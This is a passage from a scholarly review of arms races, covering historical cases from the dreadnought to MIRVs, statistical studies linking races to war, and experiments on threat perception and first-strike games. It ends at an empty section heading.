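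Britain's hardest decision was whether to build the dreadnought. In 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed a battleship armed throughout with big guns, which would make all existing battleships, most of them British, obsolete. The navy's traditional rule was never to introduce such an invention, but to be ready to outbuild anyone who did. By 1908 Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only twelve dreadnoughts to Germany's nine, so Fisher's critics thought he had thrown away a huge lead.

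Huntington believes Fisher was right to build the Dreadnought, because other navies would have built such a ship anyway. The United States authorised two similar vessels in March 1905, and Germany was moving in the same direction. British naval spending even fell, from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09. But the government overreacted in 1909, when it ordered four extra dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected Germany of secretly building faster than announced.

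Glaser's list covers only Germany's part in the Anglo-German naval race, but his conditions support Britain's decision to build more ships in response. Britain could outbuild Germany, it depended on food brought by sea, and Germany had built its fleet to put pressure on Britain. Racing did not prevent the First World War, but Britain entered it with command of the sea. Even so, both countries would probably have been better off if neither had built the extra ships.

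An earlier British decision is harder to defend. In 1889 Parliament adopted the "two-power standard", which required the Royal Navy to be at least as strong as any two other navies combined. The Royal Navy already met the standard, but Echevarria says the aim was to discourage competitors by setting it too high to match. France and Russia responded by spending more. Britain then added three battleships to the ten it had planned and started another programme of twelve. Japan and the United States soon joined in, partly because a large navy had become a mark of a great power.

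### The German army before 1914

Germany's position on land got worse while it was building battleships. Russia had been too weak to fight after its defeat by Japan in 1905, but good harvests restored its finances. In 1910 it reorganised its army to mobilise faster. In 1911 Germany fared badly in a confrontation with France over Morocco. That winter the German government gave the army priority over the navy, and laws passed in 1912 and 1913 added 166,000 troops.

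France and Russia both responded quickly. France extended military service from two years to three. Russia adopted a "Great Programme" to enlarge its army, and agreed with France on new railways that would carry Russian troops to the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18. France and Germany also overestimated each other's armies. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more.

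Germany's buildup before the First World War gave it an advantage that would soon disappear. Its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, told the chancellor in 1914 that the army had almost finished its expansion, whereas the French army was temporarily full of raw recruits. By 1917 the French and Russian reforms would have taken effect. More German spending would be politically difficult, because the government was in deficit and had already needed Socialist votes for a special wealth tax. Stevenson argues that calculations like these encouraged Germany to risk war that July, but he does not think the evidence proves that its leaders had rearmed to start a war.

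Glaser assessed Germany's buildup but did not include it among the three mistakes he named in GW Research. There is a reasonable case for the buildup, since Germany had long land borders with two allied powers, one of which was growing stronger every year. But Germany also had options that threatened its neighbours less, such as fortifying its eastern frontier. Stevenson reports that Berlin was still considering fortresses, railways and further conscription in the spring of 1914.

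Germany had caused part of the danger it faced in 1912, since the naval race had pushed Britain towards France and Russia and held back the German army. Arming may have been Germany's best option that year only because of what it had done since 1898. Historians who judge each decision separately can find the later one rational and miss that a better earlier policy would have made it unnecessary.

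Stevenson compares the years before 1914 with two earlier races on land. France rearmed after Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866. When war came in July 1870, Prussia's generals preferred to fight before the French could finish, and France's war minister thought his army was ready. Between 1887 and 1893 France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary enlarged their armies during diplomatic crises, but they did not fight. The elder Moltke recommended a preventive war against Russia in 1887, but Chancellor Bismarck overruled him.

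The second of these races ended peacefully because French fortresses blocked the quick route into France, German planners had no other promising way to attack, and the crises over the Balkans died down. Stevenson concludes that a race is most dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other, though leaders can still choose not to fight. The comparison fits Glaser's theory quite well, because fear of being overtaken led to war only when a quick victory looked possible.

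Echevarria sees the arms race before the First World War as more an effect than a cause, because governments used their armaments to intimidate one another and armed again whenever they were humiliated. Stevenson agrees that an arms race explains little without its politics, but he calls this one a necessary precondition for the war. The generals' advice in July 1914 supports him, because it depended on how far each army's expansion had progressed.

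### Japan's race with the United States

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited Japan to three battleships for every five American ones. In 1934, after nationalists and militarists had become dominant in Tokyo, Japan gave notice that it would leave the system. Huntington points out that the new leaders rejected an inequality their predecessors had accepted.

Japan could have stayed in the naval treaties. They kept its navy inferior, but they also restrained the United States, which had a far larger economy and could outbuild Japan whenever Congress agreed to pay. Japanese admirals knew this and hoped to compensate with better training and better ships, including the largest battleships ever built. They planned to win one great battle close to home before American industry could have its full effect.

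The United States was slow to respond at first, but in 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength at the end of 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Huntington regards Japan's attack in December 1941 as partly preventive, meant to forestall the loss of its naval superiority in the western Pacific. The war destroyed the Japanese fleet and ended with the occupation of Japan.

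Glaser's verdict is easy to accept for Japan, because it was challenging a much richer rival. Scott Sagan argued in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that the decision to attack in 1941 was not irrational. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders thought they had to choose between a war they might lose and giving up their conquests. His argument does not defend the choice Japan made in 1934.

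The naval race was only one cause of Japan's ruin. Washington imposed the oil embargo after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Congress voted for the huge fleet just after Germany defeated France. Japan might still have been ruined if it had built fewer battleships but invaded the same countries. Its basic error may have been expansion, for which the fleet was one of the means.

### Rearmament against Nazi Germany

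In the 1930s, by contrast, Britain and France faced a greedy state and armed late. According to *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War* (2021), people in the 1920s blamed an arms race for the First World War, and this belief inspired the League of Nations to seek worldwide limits on weapons. By the time its disarmament conference was under way, the Depression, Japan's conquest of Manchuria and Hitler's rise to power had made agreement impossible.

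Britain and France could have rearmed at once, sought an alliance with the Soviet Union, made concessions or, as some people in France and Poland proposed, attacked while Germany was still weak, but for several years they did little. Huntington blames part of the delay on Stanley Baldwin's British government, which wanted to save money and was reluctant to believe reports about the German air force. When Britain and France began to arm in earnest, Germany had a reason to strike before they caught up. Hitler had told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead would be shrinking by then.

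Britain's rearmament did not keep the peace, and may have affected when the war came, but it was still much better than not rearming. The fighters and radar stations Britain had built by 1940 kept the German air force from winning control of the sky, which Germany needed in order to invade. They were also of little use for attacking Germany, so they fit Glaser's preference for arms that protect a state without threatening others. This case is not on Pankratz's list, but Glaser's conditions clearly favour arming against a rival as greedy as Hitler's Germany.

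It's less clear that earlier rearmament would have prevented the war. It might have deterred a cautious German government, but Mearsheimer's point about reckless states applies to Hitler, who kept taking risks that alarmed his own generals. Arming earlier would at least have left Britain and France better prepared to fight. But British ministers in 1933 did not know what Hitler would do by 1939, and many believed that arms races had caused the First World War.

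### Making the American deterrent safe

In the early 1950s the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but it planned to use crowded overseas air bases that a surprise attack could destroy. Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND reported in 1954 that buying more bombers would not fix this weakness. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force later kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within minutes. In 1960 the first submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol, and missiles in underground silos followed two years later.

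American Polaris submarines are probably the best example of an arms programme that made both sides safer. They were very hard to find, so the Soviet Union had less to gain from striking first and the United States had less reason to launch in a panic. The early Polaris missiles were also too inaccurate to threaten well-protected Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union later built submarines and silos of its own. Pankratz says only that Glaser assessed the American Cold War arsenal, and gives no separate verdict on the submarines. But a force that can retaliate is central to Glaser's account of how a state can be safe without superiority.

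The American nuclear buildup of the same decade was much more questionable. By 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union roughly 1,600. The American arsenal was far larger than retaliation required, and a Soviet planner could reasonably wonder what the extra weapons were for. Historians often cite the imbalance as one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. Stevenson includes the American surge of the early 1960s among the shifts in strength that deserve study as possible danger points.

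Huntington also approved of the American hydrogen bomb, which he compared to the dreadnought. In both cases, the country that led in existing weapons had to decide whether to make them obsolete, and he thought its rival's later actions proved it right to go ahead. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen device only ten months after the United States. But that test is weaker evidence than it seems that the race was unavoidable, because news of the American effort had helped to speed up the Soviet one.

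### Several warheads on each missile

The same difficulty affects the third race on Glaser's list. In 1970 the United States began to deploy multiple-warhead missiles, or MIRVs. The main public argument for them was that more warheads could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads without adding missiles.

Putting several warheads on each missile (MIRVs) gives an advantage to whichever side fires first, even when the two sides have equal forces. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything can destroy only 500 of the other side's missiles and has none left. If each carries three, it can destroy all 1,000 with 667 of its own. If each carries ten, it needs only 200.

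American officials had reason to expect that the Soviet Union would copy the technology and might gain more from it, since its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. Soviet MIRVs entered service in the mid-1970s. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads, and the Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 of them. On the assumptions above, 200 of these missiles would have been enough to attack all 1,000 American Minuteman silos. Much of the American defence debate of the late 1970s was about this threat. American submarines could still have retaliated, so the loss of security was limited.

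Critics had proposed an alternative at the time, so this verdict does not rely only on hindsight. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge that both countries suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. Henry Kissinger, who had been Richard Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. In an editor's note to a 1987 reprint of Huntington's article, Jeremy Stone remarked that the old British naval rule would have kept the United States from going first.

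The best defence of the decision is Fisher's argument that the weapon would have been built anyway. Soviet engineers could have developed MIRVs without an American example, and the two governments failed to agree on a ban. If a ban was impossible, American restraint might only have delayed the problem. But delay would have had some value, because the United States could have watched for Soviet tests and still had time to respond.

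### Did nuclear racing pay in the end?

Some scholars reject the theory behind Glaser's verdict on nuclear weapons. He and Jervis hold that once both sides can retaliate, they are in a stalemate and neither gains much by racing further. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that American leaders in the 1970s did not believe this stalemate was secure, and competed because they thought an advantage was still possible. Green also interprets arms control partly as a way to compete, because limits on numbers moved the contest to technology, where the United States was stronger.

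*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argues that a state can lose its second-strike capability, so it has to keep working to preserve it and may be able to undermine its rival's. More accurate missiles and better surveillance both help a state threaten its rival's forces. Lieber and Press's earlier article, *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance by 2017. Green and Austin Long have described how the United States learned to track Soviet submarines and worked on ways to find mobile missiles. They also report that Soviet leaders worried about how much of their force would survive.

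On this reading, MIRVs look less like a blunder. Accurate missiles with several warheads put Soviet silos at risk, so the Soviet Union had to spend heavily on mobile missiles and buried command posts. The Reagan administration openly pursued this kind of advantage. Caspar Weinberger, its defence secretary, said that stealth bombers would force Moscow into "an enormous investment in new defensive systems" and make its existing ones obsolete.

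Defenders of the older view have several replies. Leaders' choice to compete doesn't show that the choice was wise. Jervis had already argued in the 1980s that American plans for fighting a nuclear war ignored what the weapons could do. Even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Soviet force of 10,000 warheads would have left 500, more than the 400 in McNamara's estimate. And a government that fears for its weapons may launch them at the first warning of an attack, even though the warning could be false.

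Glaser makes a similar argument about China in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), written with Steve Fetter. They conclude that the United States should not try to acquire the ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force. They expect that the benefits would be small and that the attempt would increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis and worsen relations. Stone made a simpler objection in 1987, arguing that the Soviet Union could keep a devastating deterrent without matching every American advance, while the money spent on racing would weaken the United States economically.

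Green, Lieber and Press make a strong case that the nuclear stalemate looked less secure to the governments concerned than to many theorists. It is harder to say what the United States gained. The Soviet Union made large concessions at the end of the Cold War, but its economy was failing and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, so it is uncertain how much the nuclear balance contributed. Even if the race served the United States, it did so by making its rival less secure, and people in other countries had to live with any extra risk of war it created.

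### Races as a substitute for war

Huntington thought arms races could take the place of wars as well as lead to them. In the eighteenth century a state that wanted more power usually needed more territory, which it had to take from someone. By the end of the nineteenth century the great powers had divided up the available colonies, but a state could still become stronger by building weapons at home. The rival could then do the same. A race that lasted gave both sides time to get used to the new balance, so he thought the risk of war was highest at the beginning and fell as the race went on.

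He also thought that races in numbers were more dangerous than races in new technology. He compared a race in numbers to a marathon, and a race in technology to a series of sprints that each begin from a new starting line.

| | Race in numbers | Race in technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Balance of power** | The richer or more determined side pulls ahead for good | Each new weapon reduces the old lead |
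| **Cost** | Takes a growing share of national resources | Mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones |
| **People involved** | Much of the population, whose hostility governments stir up | Mainly scientists and specialist firms |
| **Likely course** | Ends in war, an agreement or victory for one side | Can continue for a long time |

Huntington's best example is the naval rivalry between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century. In May 1861 France had fifteen armoured warships built or under construction and Britain seven, although the British navy was much larger overall. Britain had regained the lead by 1866, with nineteen to thirteen, and France gave up the contest without a war. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867. Huntington expected any technological lead in the Cold War to be brief too, because separate teams working on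 the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. He concluded that a race in technology might be "a most desirable form of competition" for the two superpowers.

Stevenson's three races on land give Huntington's theory only mixed support. The one before 1914 was mainly about numbers of soldiers and ended in war, as Huntington would expect, but so did the race of 1866–70, in which new rifles and artillery mattered most. A race in numbers may also be a result of the danger of war rather than its cause. Stone suggested that a government planning to fight soon will buy more of the weapons it already has, while one that expects years of peace has time for long research projects. MIRVs are a further problem for the theory, since this new technology left the two sides roughly equal but still made it more attractive to strike first.

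### What case studies can prove

Judging whether an arms race was a mistake requires estimating what would have happened without it. Historians can do this fairly confidently for the German navy after 1907, because Germany's plan relied on other powers being hostile to Britain, and they no longer were. The judgment is much less certain for MIRVs, because it depends on what Soviet engineers would have done without an American lead. Hindsight also affects these judgments. If Germany had won quickly in 1914, historians might now describe the laws that expanded its army as prudent.

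The choice of cases also matters. Scholars study famous races, and many are famous because a great war followed. Far fewer people know about the buildup of 1887–93. Successful restraint is even easier to overlook, because it leaves no race to study. From 1865 to 1884 Britain and France kept their naval budgets almost constant, with the French navy about two-thirds the size of the British, and neither seems to have suffered for it. A list of arms races leaves out both periods like this and weak states that did not arm and lost their independence, so nobody can use it to tell how often restraint works.

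The cases are not independent of each other either. Germany's naval race shaped its later choices on land, and the memory of 1914 delayed rearmament in the 1930s. Six or seven linked decisions by a few great powers can't establish a general rate of success. Pankratz doubts that such examples can guide policy, which seems too pessimistic. The peaceful end of the race of 1887–93 is enough to disprove the claim that large armaments inevitably lead to war. The cases also reveal causes that a count of wars would miss, such as an advantage that is about to expire or a rival's new ally.

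## Statistics on arms races and war

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how often arms races end in war by counting disputes, confrontations in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most disputes end without a war. If disputes between states that have been in an arms race lead to war more often than other disputes, the race may be part of the reason.

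### Three counts

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) examined 99 disputes between great powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, used it to estimate how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two growth rates together. He treated a high product as a sign that both powers had been arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that a race is at least an early warning of war and may well help cause it.

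Diehl (1983), in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this result with great-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, after changing both the coding of the disputes and the arms race index. In this count 3 of 13 disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, against 9 of the other 73. A gap of that size would appear by chance about three times in ten even if races had nothing to do with war. (The article's abstract gives the share of buildups that led to war as 25% and the share of wars without a buildup as almost 77%. These figures seem to have changed places. A quarter of the wars followed a buildup, and 77% of the buildups did not lead to war.)

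In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. One test applied Diehl's index to 257 great-power disputes. War followed 14 of the 53 disputes with an arms race and 17 of the 204 without one, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Every combination of measure and list that she tested showed a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and war.

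| | Disputes after a race | Became wars | Other disputes | Became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

Even in Sample's count, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars did not follow an arms race.

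### What moved the numbers

The biggest difference between Wallace and Diehl is how they counted the world wars. Wallace's 99 disputes include 26 wars, while Diehl's 86 include only 12. Wallace counted each pair of enemies separately, so a war of three allies against two opponents would count as six wars. He also included pairs that joined a war already under way, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. Nearly all the great powers had been arming before both world wars, so this method counted two events as many separate cases of an arms race ending in war. Suppose 18 of the 23 wars that Wallace found after arms races were between pairs of enemies in the world wars. Counting those 18 as two would cut the rate from 23 in 28 to 7 in 12, or 58%.

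Wallace's index also has problems. It multiplies the two states' rates of spending growth, so the product is 100 if both grow by 10% a year, but also if one grows by 20% and the other by 5%, which looks more like a one-sided buildup. Wallace did not publish the index values, and Diehl could not reproduce them.

Diehl's result is also weak, but because it rests on only 13 disputes, three of which ended in war. One more war among them would have raised the rate from 23% to 31%, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 54%. Diehl showed that Wallace's figures were much too high, but 13 cases are far too few to show that arms races are harmless.

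Sample tested the objection about the world wars by removing the disputed pairs, and her results barely changed. She also questioned what should count as a peaceful outcome. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending without war were between countries that fought each other within five years. Judged only by its immediate outcome, the Moroccan crisis of 1911 ended peacefully, although France and Germany were at war three years later. This is a good reason to follow each pair for longer. But a fair comparison must also follow disputes without a race for five years, since some of those countries will also have gone to war in that time.

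All these measures rely on military budgets, so they can miss a race in technology. Huntington pointed out that British naval spending fell in the first years of the dreadnought race. An index of spending could therefore record that period as a lull. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking for less reliance on spending data, and for studies that include smaller countries and allow for other causes of war.

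### Smaller states, and the years after 1945

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) covers disputes between states of every size. Mutual buildups were associated with a higher chance of war in disputes between two great powers and between two smaller states, but not between a great power and a smaller state. This may be because both sides in an unequal dispute already have a fair idea of who would win, and a few years of arming rarely change that. Sample also found that disputes over territory were much more likely than other disputes to become wars, under almost all conditions.

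Sample found no tendency for disputes among great powers to escalate after 1945, and the patterns for the other two groups also changed substantially. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but the Cold War alliances and the memory of two world wars date from the same years, so comparing the periods before and after 1945 cannot separate their effects. Great powers have also fought each other so rarely since then that there is little variation to explain. Applying the older rates to the United States and China assumes that the wars of 1914 and 1939 are still a guide to how two nuclear powers behave.

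### The disputes that never happened

If arming deters a rival, the main benefit is that some disputes never begin. A researcher who starts from a list of disputes cannot measure this benefit, because deterrence has already failed in every case on the list. This selection problem affects all three counts above.

The share of disputes that become wars can be a misleading measure of whether arms races make war more likely. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 similar pairs do not. The pairs that do not race have 40 disputes, and 8 of these become wars. The pairs that race are more careful and have only 10 disputes, but these are the most serious ones, and 5 become wars. Someone who looks only at disputes would conclude that racing raises the risk of war from 20% to 50%, even though the pairs that race fight fewer wars.

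In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors, between 1816 and 1993. Rivals had more disputes and more wars while they were racing, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if races deterred. Hostility between two states might have produced both the race and the war, so they also used a two-stage statistical model of whether a dispute begins and whether it then becomes a war. Races were still associated with more disputes and more wars in this model.

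This is better evidence than the earlier counts, and it suggests that the deterrence model does not describe the typical arms race well. None of these studies found that mutual buildups made war less likely. However, the two-stage model can correct for hidden hostility only if its assumptions about how that hostility works are roughly right, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

### Cause or symptom

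Crescenzi and Diehl distinguish three ways arms races and wars could be connected. A race might cause war directly, for example by giving one side a reason to attack before the other catches up. It might also cause war indirectly, perhaps by provoking disputes that later escalate. Or the link might be spurious, with an old quarrel producing both the race and the war. In 2011, Rider, Findley and Diehl asked whether rivalry explains both.

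Sample's count of 257 disputes cannot settle whether arms races make war more likely. Suppose that 72 of the disputes were between bitter enemies, and that 45 of these followed an arms race, compared with only 8 of the other 185. The table gives three sets of probabilities that a dispute becomes a war. Rounded to the nearest whole number, each set produces the totals Sample found, 14 wars after a race and 17 without one.

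| Effect of racing on bitter enemies | Bitter enemies that raced | Bitter enemies that did not race | All other disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raises the risk of war** | 30% | 20% | 6.5% |
| **Makes no difference** | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| **Lowers the risk of war** | 30% | 40% | 3.5% |

In the last row, racing prevents wars between bitter enemies, yet disputes that follow a race still become wars three times as often as other disputes, because states race mostly when they are already in danger. The example assumes that this tendency is strong, with more than 60% of the bitter enemies racing and only about 4% of the others. If it were much weaker, hostility could not explain the whole gap.

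The table supports Glaser's point that an arms race can end in war and still have been a state's best policy, as with Britain's rearmament in the 1930s. A link between races and wars therefore does not show whether states were right or wrong to race, since the first row of the table fits the figures just as well.

Gibler and colleagues narrow the problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals. But rivalries differ in intensity, and the same one can be calm in one decade and close to war in the next. Nioutsikos, in a case study of Greece and Turkey, argues that rivalry is too broad a category to show which mutual buildups are driven by an arms race. Two hostile neighbours may both be arming because of a third country, or because both have more money to spend.

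Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War*, defends the view that arming is one of several steps by which states bring war closer. On this view, a territorial quarrel is dangerous but seldom leads to war unless governments make it worse through policies such as arms buildups. Her historical analysis confirms that states anticipate war and prepare for it. In wars over long-standing territorial quarrels, though, she found that the final preparations came only after relations had been worsening for years, so that kind of foresight cannot explain the earlier buildups. This weakens the claim that states arm merely because they see a war coming, although a quarrel worsening for other reasons could also have prompted the earlier buildups.

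### Military spending since 1948

One way to reduce the problem is to compare each country with itself. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) did this in *Military Spending and War*, using 75 years of data on 161 countries. For each year, they recorded how much a country spent on its armed forces and whether it was involved in an armed conflict, including civil wars, that killed at least 25 people in battle that year. They removed each country's usual level of conflict and the worldwide level for that year, and adjusted for whether the country had been fighting the year before. A country with permanently hostile neighbours will spend more and fight more, but this doesn't affect the result because the comparison is between that country's years of higher and lower spending.

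Before these adjustments, a 12% rise in spending, the size of an average yearly change, was associated with a 1.9% higher chance of conflict. After them, the link almost disappeared. Benmelech and Monteiro found no sign that higher spending brought on conflict in the next two or three years, and a 12% rise was associated with about a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later. Since countries in the data were in conflict in 26% of years, that is a drop of about half a percentage point. If a country raised its spending by 12% every year for ten years, its budget would triple, and by their estimate its chance of conflict would fall by 8.3%, from about 26% to 24%.

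Benmelech and Monteiro expect the main bias in their estimates to make military spending look more dangerous than it is, because governments that see a war coming spend more. They therefore treat the estimates as upper limits and think the true effect may be more peaceful. That follows only if fear of war is the main factor missing from their equation. A government that gains firmer control of its country can collect more taxes, buy more weapons and also face fewer revolts, which would make spending look more peaceful than it is. Controlling for national income did not change their results, but income is a crude measure of a government's control. They calculate that missing factors would need to be at least 1.5 times as important as the measured ones to eliminate the long-run effect. Even so, they caution against reading the long-run estimates as causal, though the paper's abstract mostly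 omits this warning.

The headline result is also less relevant to arms races than it first seems. When Benmelech and Monteiro separated the types of conflict, they found that the whole decline came from fighting between governments and rebels. Spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states, which occurred in only 3% of the observations. In democracies, a 12% rise in spending was associated with a 3.6% lower long-run chance of conflict, while in autocracies it had little effect and the estimate was slightly positive. When they used only the data up to a given year, the short-run estimate stayed positive until 1997, although it had declined gradually since the 1970s. The finding that buildups do not cause conflict therefore depends a good deal on data from recent decades, when most conflicts have been civil wars.

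One state's military spending is a poor measure of an arms race, because a race requires two states responding to each other. A military budget may grow because of a rebellion, a pay rise for soldiers or a rival's new missiles, and a rival may or may not respond to the increase. The average effect of spending on the risk of war could be close to zero even if mutual races were dangerous and one-sided buildups made a state safer.

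Benmelech and Monteiro come closer to the question by studying pairs of countries, but they measure each pair's arming by adding the two military budgets together. If one state spends 100 and the other 50, the total rises to 200 whether the first alone adds 50 or each adds a third, though only the second case could be a race. For the United States and Cuba, the total is almost entirely American spending. Using this measure, they found no significant effect on direct conflict between the states in a pair, based on at most 40 conflicts. When they included indirect conflict, such as one state arming the other's enemies, an 11% rise in joint spending was associated with a chance of conflict about 5% lower ten years later. That chance was only about 2% a year to begin with, so the change is roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

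Benmelech and Monteiro's sample has another form of the selection problem. They kept only pairs of countries that had been in direct or indirect conflict at least once since 1948, because pairs such as Nigeria and Chile would never fight whatever they spent. This also excludes any rivals whose arming deterred every conflict between them. When they included all pairs, they found no significant effect.

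They did find that arming makes wars deadlier. A 12% rise in the combined spending of everyone in a conflict went with 1.8% more battle deaths per year, while a country that raised its own spending by that much lost 3.4% fewer of its people in battle. Those lower losses help explain why a government might want to arm even if arming does little to prevent war. The extra deaths that went with higher combined spending fall partly on the rival and on other countries, which Glaser's test leaves out.

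### The comparison that would be needed

To find out whether racing was a mistake, a researcher would have to compare states that raced with states that did not but were alike in the variables of Glaser's theory. The researcher would have to measure those variables before the buildup began, and then follow every pair for the same number of years whether or not a dispute broke out.

Finding such states is hard because governments rarely decide to race at random. A jump in the oil price might help, if it let some governments buy weapons they would not otherwise have bought. Their later record could then be compared with that of similar states without oil. The comparison would still be imperfect, because oil money can also pay for a war or make a country more tempting to invade.

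Glaser asks whether racing was better than the state's best alternative. But a researcher who groups alliances, fortresses, treaties and inaction together as "no arms race" tests only whether racing was better than the average of these alternatives, which is an easier standard to meet.

Avoiding war is also too narrow a measure of success. In 1940 the Soviet Union took over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania almost without fighting, and a count of wars would record that as peace. A useful study would have to include lost territory and forced concessions, along with the cost of the weapons.

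Glaser's distinction between rational and suboptimal races would be hard to test even with better data. He judged nearly all the twentieth-century buildups he examined to be suboptimal. If most other races were suboptimal too, his theory predicts what Gibler and colleagues found, that states which race usually fight more. To show that rational races are different, a statistician would need to compare a good number of them with the rest, and Glaser identified hardly any.

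## Experiments and simulation games on arming and racing

Historians and statisticians can only study arms races that actually happened. An experimenter can randomly assign volunteers to different situations, such as facing a rival who is about to grow stronger, and compare what they do. Random assignment removes the problem that hostile states are the ones most likely to race. The experiments are useful here because the theories depend on what people infer from a rival's buildup and what they do when they are afraid.

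### How people read a buildup

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people, like the leaders Jervis studied, overlook how threatening their own side looks. They found evidence of this tendency in both countries, and it was stronger among Chinese respondents.

They also tested the usual remedy of getting people to see things from the other side. This changed the policies that respondents supported, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. Summarizing the study, Quek writes that perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are threatened. For instance, an American who imagines how Beijing sees Taiwan might conclude that China will never drop its claim, and so want more weapons. This may not be a mistake, since someone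 who thinks hard about a rival may rightly decide that it is greedy.

Empathy may help more when the subject is a treaty. According to *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, considering another state's perspective increases support for international agreements, although party loyalty weakens the effect. Abbe (2026), reviewing behavioural research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also questions whether empathy reliably corrects misperception.

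Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, instead reminded respondents of one consideration that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: that arms for defence can differ from arms for attack, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, or that each side's fears increase the other's. None of these reminders readily reduced the sense of threat in surveys of both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023.

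The first of those reminders is Jervis's differentiation, so the result seems to count against the hope that defensive arms will reassure a rival. The test is weak, though, because a sentence in a questionnaire doesn't show respondents what the rival has bought.

Growing stronger does not seem to make people feel safer either. *The Damocles Delusion* reports an American experiment in which rising national power made people see more threat than declining power did. In Cold War documents on US foreign policy, officials' sense of American power was also associated with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. On Glaser's theory, a state that wins an arms race should feel able to stop. But if strength makes leaders more fearful, they may keep arming after the reason for it has gone.

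Experiments on costly signals have had mixed results. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) describes three experiments in which players with a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to burn money to prove it, but their opponents did not back down as the senders expected. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018), members of the Israeli parliament did take costly signals as evidence of resolve, though some found them much more credible than others did. Both studies concern threats, and a state that holds back in order to look peaceful may be harder or easier to believe.

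### Attacking out of fear

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) describe a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything earned so far, has much poorer prospects and can no longer strike the attacker. Deactivating someone is hostile, but it is also self-protective. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

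A little suspicion can be enough to justify an attack. In an invented example, a player ends up with 100 if nobody attacks, 90 after striking first and 20 after being struck. If the chance of being struck is *p*, holding back yields 100 − 80*p* on average, so striking first is better when *p* is above 12.5%. A player who sees a 5% chance that the opponent is spiteful should hold back. But if the player sees a further 10% chance that the opponent will strike out of fear, the total rises to 15% and the player should attack. Kydd's model also depends on these two levels of doubt, about whether the opponent is hostile and whether the opponent is afraid.

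Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* found that under certain circumstances people will pay to attack to protect what they have, although they would clearly earn more by staying passive. The presence of a threat can be enough to prompt an attack, even when there is no good reason to expect the other player to carry it out.

Quek (2016), in *Nuclear Proliferation and the Use of Nuclear Options*, gave players a nuclear option with an advantage for whoever used it first. Pairs mostly kept the peace, but groups of more than two were much more likely to use the option. This matters for AI if several states or companies get close to AGI at about the same time, since most of the models have only two players.

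The rules of the first-strike games give players the weapon, so the games are better evidence of what armed people do to each other than of whether people would choose to arm.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

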